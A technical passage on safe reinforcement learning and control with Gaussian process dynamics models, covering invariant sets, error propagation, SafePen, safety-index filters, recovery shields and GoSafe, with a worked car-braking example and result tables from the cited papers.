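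An algorithm that must never run an unsafe test on any possible function can only repeat settings that it already knows to be safe. This also limits the conformal approach. In a search of 50 tests with noiseless measurements, a 1% limit on unsafe tests permits none, because a single unsafe test would be 2% of the total. A search that guarantees this limit for every function can therefore never try a new setting.

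## Systems that move: many predictions in a row

In a safe search, each test has one setting and one result. A moving system takes many actions in a row, and each action changes the state in which the next one has to work. The usual model is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + Δ(xₜ, uₜ) + noise

where xₜ is the state at step t, such as a car's position and speed, and uₜ is the action. A GP learns Δ, the change over one step. The forbidden region is now a set of states, such as every position beyond a wall.

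The policy, the function that picks the actions, is designed, while the dynamics Δ are measured. Making the GP predict that the car never passes the wall would only hide a crash, so the methods below restrict what the controller does.

### A safe state with no safe future

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, simulated a 1,000 kg car whose controller can apply at most 2,000 N of force, which limits braking to 2 m/s². The car starts at 10 m/s, and the controller acts every half second.

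Suppose there is a wall 20 m ahead. The stopping distance is 10²/(2 × 2), or 25 m, so the car will hit the wall whatever the controller does. With full braking, it stays short of the wall for the next five steps and crashes during the sixth at about 4.5 m/s. A check of only the next state would even let the car accelerate now, because it would still be 14.75 m from the wall half a second later.

The remedy is to keep the car in an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves under a particular controller. For full braking, one such set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/4, where v is the speed. Full braking is the backup controller, a simple policy that engineers trust to keep the system in the set.

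At 30 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car can safely hold its speed for one more step, because it will then have exactly the 25 m it needs to stop. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, it will be 24.75 m from the wall at 11 m/s and need 30.25 m. A safe controller has to reject that action, even though the crash would still be seconds away.

### How the uncertainty grows

When the dynamics come from a GP, the predicted state is a distribution, and the next prediction has to start from that distribution. Polymenakos and colleagues build on PILCO, a 2011 method for learning controllers from few trials, which repeats four steps:

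1. Describe the current state by a normal distribution.
2. Work out the distribution of the action that the policy would choose.
3. Pass both through the GP. The exact result is not normal, so compute its mean and variance and use a normal distribution with the same values. This is called moment matching.
4. Add the predicted change to the state, including the covariance between the two.

These formulas add new model uncertainty at every step, treating the GP's errors at successive steps as unrelated. But an error in a learned function tends to persist. For example, if the brakes are weaker than the model predicts, they are weaker at every step.

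Suppose the model predicts a deceleration of 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. After ten steps of braking from 10 m/s, the car should have travelled 25 m:

| Errors at successive steps | Standard deviation of speed | Standard deviation of position | Chance of having passed a wall 27 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.32 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.4% |
| The same at every step | 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m | 21% |

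Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) warned in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* that this independence assumption can lead to failures in safety-critical applications. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) showed in *The Past Does Matter* that earlier work had wrongly made it.

Sampling can preserve the correlation. A program draws the change at the first state, treats it as data for the rest of that path, and then draws the next change. It can also draw whole dynamics functions and follow each one. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* does this in a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. The controller discards sampled functions that new measurements contradict, and the paper's theory guarantees safety and stability while it runs. The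 plan is more cautious as a result, because it also needs a margin for noise and for the gap between the true function and the nearest sample.

### Penalties in policy search

PILCO improves a policy inside the GP model before trying it on the real system. SafePen, an algorithm by Polymenakos and colleagues, adds safety to both steps. It searches for a policy that maximises R + ξQ, where R is the expected reward, Q is the estimated probability that the whole trial stays safe, and ξ is a weight. It then runs the policy only if Q exceeds a threshold, which was 0.9 in the car simulation. If Q is too low, SafePen raises ξ and searches again. If Q is comfortably high, it lowers ξ to allow better performance.

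SafePen calculates Q by multiplying the probabilities of being safe at each step. When risks at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, the product overstates the total risk. This may offset some of the overconfidence in the individual predictions, but the two errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

In the simulation, the car had to cross a junction without hitting a second car. Each method had 48 runs of up to 15 trials:

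| Method | Trials | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 1 | 720 | 614 | 85% |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 20 | 720 | 81 | 11% |
| SafePen | 526 | 30 | 5.7% |

The best fixed penalty had a slightly lower collision rate than SafePen, but nobody would know in advance to set its weight to 10. Doubling that weight made collisions more common. SafePen kept its collision rate below the permitted 10% without this tuning, although in one run it never found a policy safe enough to try.

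A second comparison isolated the effect of the safety check by using the same form of penalty throughout. With a starting weight of 5, a fixed penalty led to 36 collisions in 240 trials, while adding the check and raising the weight when necessary led to none in 138 trials.

SafePen also controlled the heating of two simulated rooms with a shared air supply. It had to warm one room without letting the other exceed 20.5 °C. Ordinary PILCO broke this limit in an average of 4.5 out of five 12-hour episodes, while SafePen never broke it and had almost the same temperature error. SafePen was also tested on a simulated swimming robot with limits on its joint angles, where it broke a limit in an average of one episode out of ten, the rate its threshold allowed.

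These figures exclude the data collected before the first model existed, which for the swimmer came from ten episodes of a random policy. On a real machine, engineers would need a safe way to gather that data.

### A safety index that filters actions

A filter can leave the learned policy alone and correct its actions one at a time. Zhao, He and Liu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, give every state a number, the safety index. In the form they end up using, it is

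φ = d_min − d − kḋ

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the smallest permitted distance and ḋ the rate at which the distance changes. A state is acceptable if φ is at most zero. The last term raises the index when the system is approaching the obstacle, so a state can fail the test while it is still far away.

For the car, with d_min = 0, the condition becomes d ≥ kv. For speeds up to 10 m/s, k must be at least 5 seconds, or the car could reach a state where even full braking would not keep the index below zero. With k = 5 seconds, the filter requires 50 m at 10 m/s, twice the true stopping distance.

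At each step, the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps a cautious upper bound on the next index within its limit. The bound adds a multiple of the GP's standard deviation to the index at the predicted state. To make sure that a suitable action always exists, Zhao and colleagues collect data on a grid of states before training begins and choose k from the results. They assume that:

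- the dynamics are deterministic and the measurements have no noise
- engineers know how fast the dynamics and distances can change
- from every state, some action can increase ḋ.

The full theory was tested on a simulated two-joint arm near a wall. The test needed 2,516 samples and gave k = 2.54. With this value, every state checked across the arm's range had a permitted action, whereas with k = 0.1 many states had none. The index also stayed within its limit for 2,000 simulated steps of one millisecond each, a total of only two seconds.

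For larger robots in Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks, the filter cut violations to about 1% of those made by PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that trains a policy by trial and error to earn reward. But Zhao and colleagues had to replace the GP with a deep approximation, for which the error bound does not hold, so the 1% is an experimental result without a guarantee. Collecting data on a grid is also difficult with real equipment, because someone has to put the system into each state, including fast approaches to the wall.

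### Constraints on a controller's settings

One way to avoid chained GP predictions is to model the outcome of a whole trial. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2023), in *Learning safety in model-based reinforcement learning using MPC and Gaussian processes*, start with a predictive controller that has adjustable settings. After each trial they record the worst constraint violation at any step and fit a GP that predicts it from the settings. The learning algorithm may then move only to settings that are safe with a probability of at least 90% according to the GP model.

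The approach resembles SafeOpt but does not need a safe starting point. If no update meets the 90% requirement, the algorithm lowers the requirement until one does. This happened mostly in early trials, when the GP had little data. The 90% is therefore only a target, which the algorithm lowers when the model is least reliable. Airaldi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable where safety must be guaranteed.

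In a simulation, a quadrotor flew through gusts of wind with a controller whose model of the drone was initially wrong by about 20%. Over 50 episodes, averaged across 100 simulations, two versions of the method had 57% and 64% fewer unsafe episodes than the same learning algorithm without the GP. One version started without data and the other had five points from earlier simulations.

The method assumes that the controller's settings alone determine safety. A different starting position or a stronger wind can make the same settings unsafe, so every trial has to repeat nearly the same task.

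### Shielding with a backup policy

The most direct use of an invariant set is a shield, which lets a learned policy act only while the backup controller could still rescue the system. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, carry out the check with GP formulas instead of samples:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
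2. The GP predicts the result of that action, followed by up to N steps under the backup policy.
3. Around each predicted state, the shield draws an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability.
4. If every ellipsoid avoids the forbidden states and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the system carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the backup action.

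This lets the system leave the invariant set as long as it can get back. The proof is by induction. A system that starts in the invariant set can return to it, and the shield permits a new action only if a return will remain possible with probability at least 1 − ε. The risks for all steps add up, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step gives at least a 98% chance of completing 200 steps safely.

Checking such a small risk by sampling would take about 46,000 simulated paths per action. For a cart balancing a pole, with 20 backup steps and 1,000 data points, the formulas took 1.65 seconds, while just 5,000 samples took 36 seconds. Even 1.65 seconds per action would be too slow to balance a real pole.

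Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with two reinforcement learning methods that limit violations only on average, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Each cell gives the share of unsafe episodes at the end of training, followed by the reward:

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with a speed target | 0%, 31 | 2.0%, 152 | 18.9%, 171 |
| Car escaping a valley | 0%, 91 | 0.5%, −30 | 11.6%, 73 |
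| Navigation past one obstacle | 0%, 23 | 6.1%, 15 | 100%, 34 |
| Navigation past two obstacles | 0%, 16 | 7.6%, 9 | 100%, 33 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 0%, 1,000 | 2.4%, 1,005 | 100%, 624 |

The shield averaged zero violations over five runs in each of the ten tasks, though it sometimes reduced reward substantially. However, the competing methods had no backup controller. Two older shields also had no violations, but they were given the exact dynamics and tested without noise.

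The zeros come from the end of training. Earlier, the GP's uncertainty estimates were poor and the shielded system broke its constraints. The theorem does not cover this period because it assumes that the GP's error bounds already hold. It also assumes that the predicted distributions are close to normal, which Goodall and Belardinelli tested in their appendix with 5,000 sampled paths per task. On the first obstacle task, the distributions failed the test at every step from 12 to 20. They describe the departures from normality as mostly negligible, and a test with so many samples can detect small ones. But a shield that allows a risk of only 0.01% depends on the far tails of the distributions, where small departures matter most.

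The ellipsoids are also smaller than the guarantee requires. The paper sizes them using a normal distribution with one variable, so with the default multiplier of 3.82, an ellipsoid around a four-dimensional state contains about 99.4% of the distribution instead of 99.99%. The risk of crossing one straight boundary at one step is still below 0.01%, but a check covers many steps and often several boundaries.

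Persistent errors are another problem for the method because it uses PILCO's formulas. In the braking example, a car 28.4 m from the wall would have only a 0.01% risk of hitting it if the errors were independent, but the risk is 12% if the error in the braking force is the same at every step.

### Stopping a trial in time

SafeOpt cannot reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe gap, because it judges each controller before the trial and then lets the trial run to the end. *GoSafe* uses the fact that many failures take time to develop. It learns which combinations of controller settings and starting states are safe, in three stages:

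1. Run SafeOpt from the normal starting state.
2. Vary the starting state as well, to find out from which states the known controllers can recover.
3. Try settings anywhere in the search range while monitoring the state. If the state approaches the border of the region where a known controller can recover, switch to that controller.

If a trial in the third stage ends without a switch, its settings join the safe set, and the first two stages explore the region around them. A stopped trial may have been harmless, so GoSafe can repeat it once the recoverable region has grown.

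In a test on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm, GoSafe tuned two controller gains. Most third-stage trials ended with a switch to the backup, but one eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. An ordinary constrained search found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe needed far more trials, including 100 in the second stage alone.

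GoSafe's safety theorem relies on the same RKHS norm assumption as SafeOpt's, and it also assumes continuous monitoring. Real sensors take readings at intervals, so the switch has to happen early enough to allow for movement between readings. The pendulum's sensors gave a reading every 20 milliseconds. A car moving at 10 m/s with a reading every half second would need at least 5 m of extra margin, because it could travel that far between readings. GoSafe cannot prevent a failure that develops fully between two readings, such as an explosion.

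GoSafe can also miss the best controller. If that controller passes through states from which no known backup can recover, GoSafe stops every trial of it, even if the trial would have ended safely.

### Missing backups and changing dynamics

Finding a backup controller can be harder than learning the task. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli designed a controller that holds the robot upright, but the invariant set they could verify was tiny, so the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but never learned to hop.

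Designing a backup also requires knowledge of the system. Goodall and Belardinelli treat the dynamics as unknown during learning, but they calculated their backup controllers from the simulator's dynamics near a balanced state. A backup can also stop being valid when the surroundings change. For example, braking protects the car from a wall but not from a lorry close behind it. The shield can handle moving obstacles if their motion is known, but learning how they move remains an open problem.

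The dynamics can change after training. Suppose rain halves the car's maximum deceleration to 1 m/s², so stopping from 10 m/s takes 50 m instead of 25 m. A GP trained on a dry road still predicts 25 m, with little uncertainty because it has plenty of data at these speeds. A shield using this model would let the car continue at 10 m/s until it was well within 50 m of the wall. If the car starts braking 35 m from the wall, it hits it at 5.5 m/s.

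New measurements correct the model only slowly if the old ones stay in the data set. With 900 dry-road measurements and 100 wet ones at the same speeds, the GP predicts a deceleration of about 1.9 m/s² and a stopping distance of 26 m. Refitting the noise level does not solve this, because the model then treats the difference between wet and dry braking as random noise that largely averages out over a stop. Engineers can include road condition as an input if the car can measure it. Otherwise they need a separate alarm for repeated prediction errors in the same direction, and a larger stopping margin until the model's predictions are accurate again.
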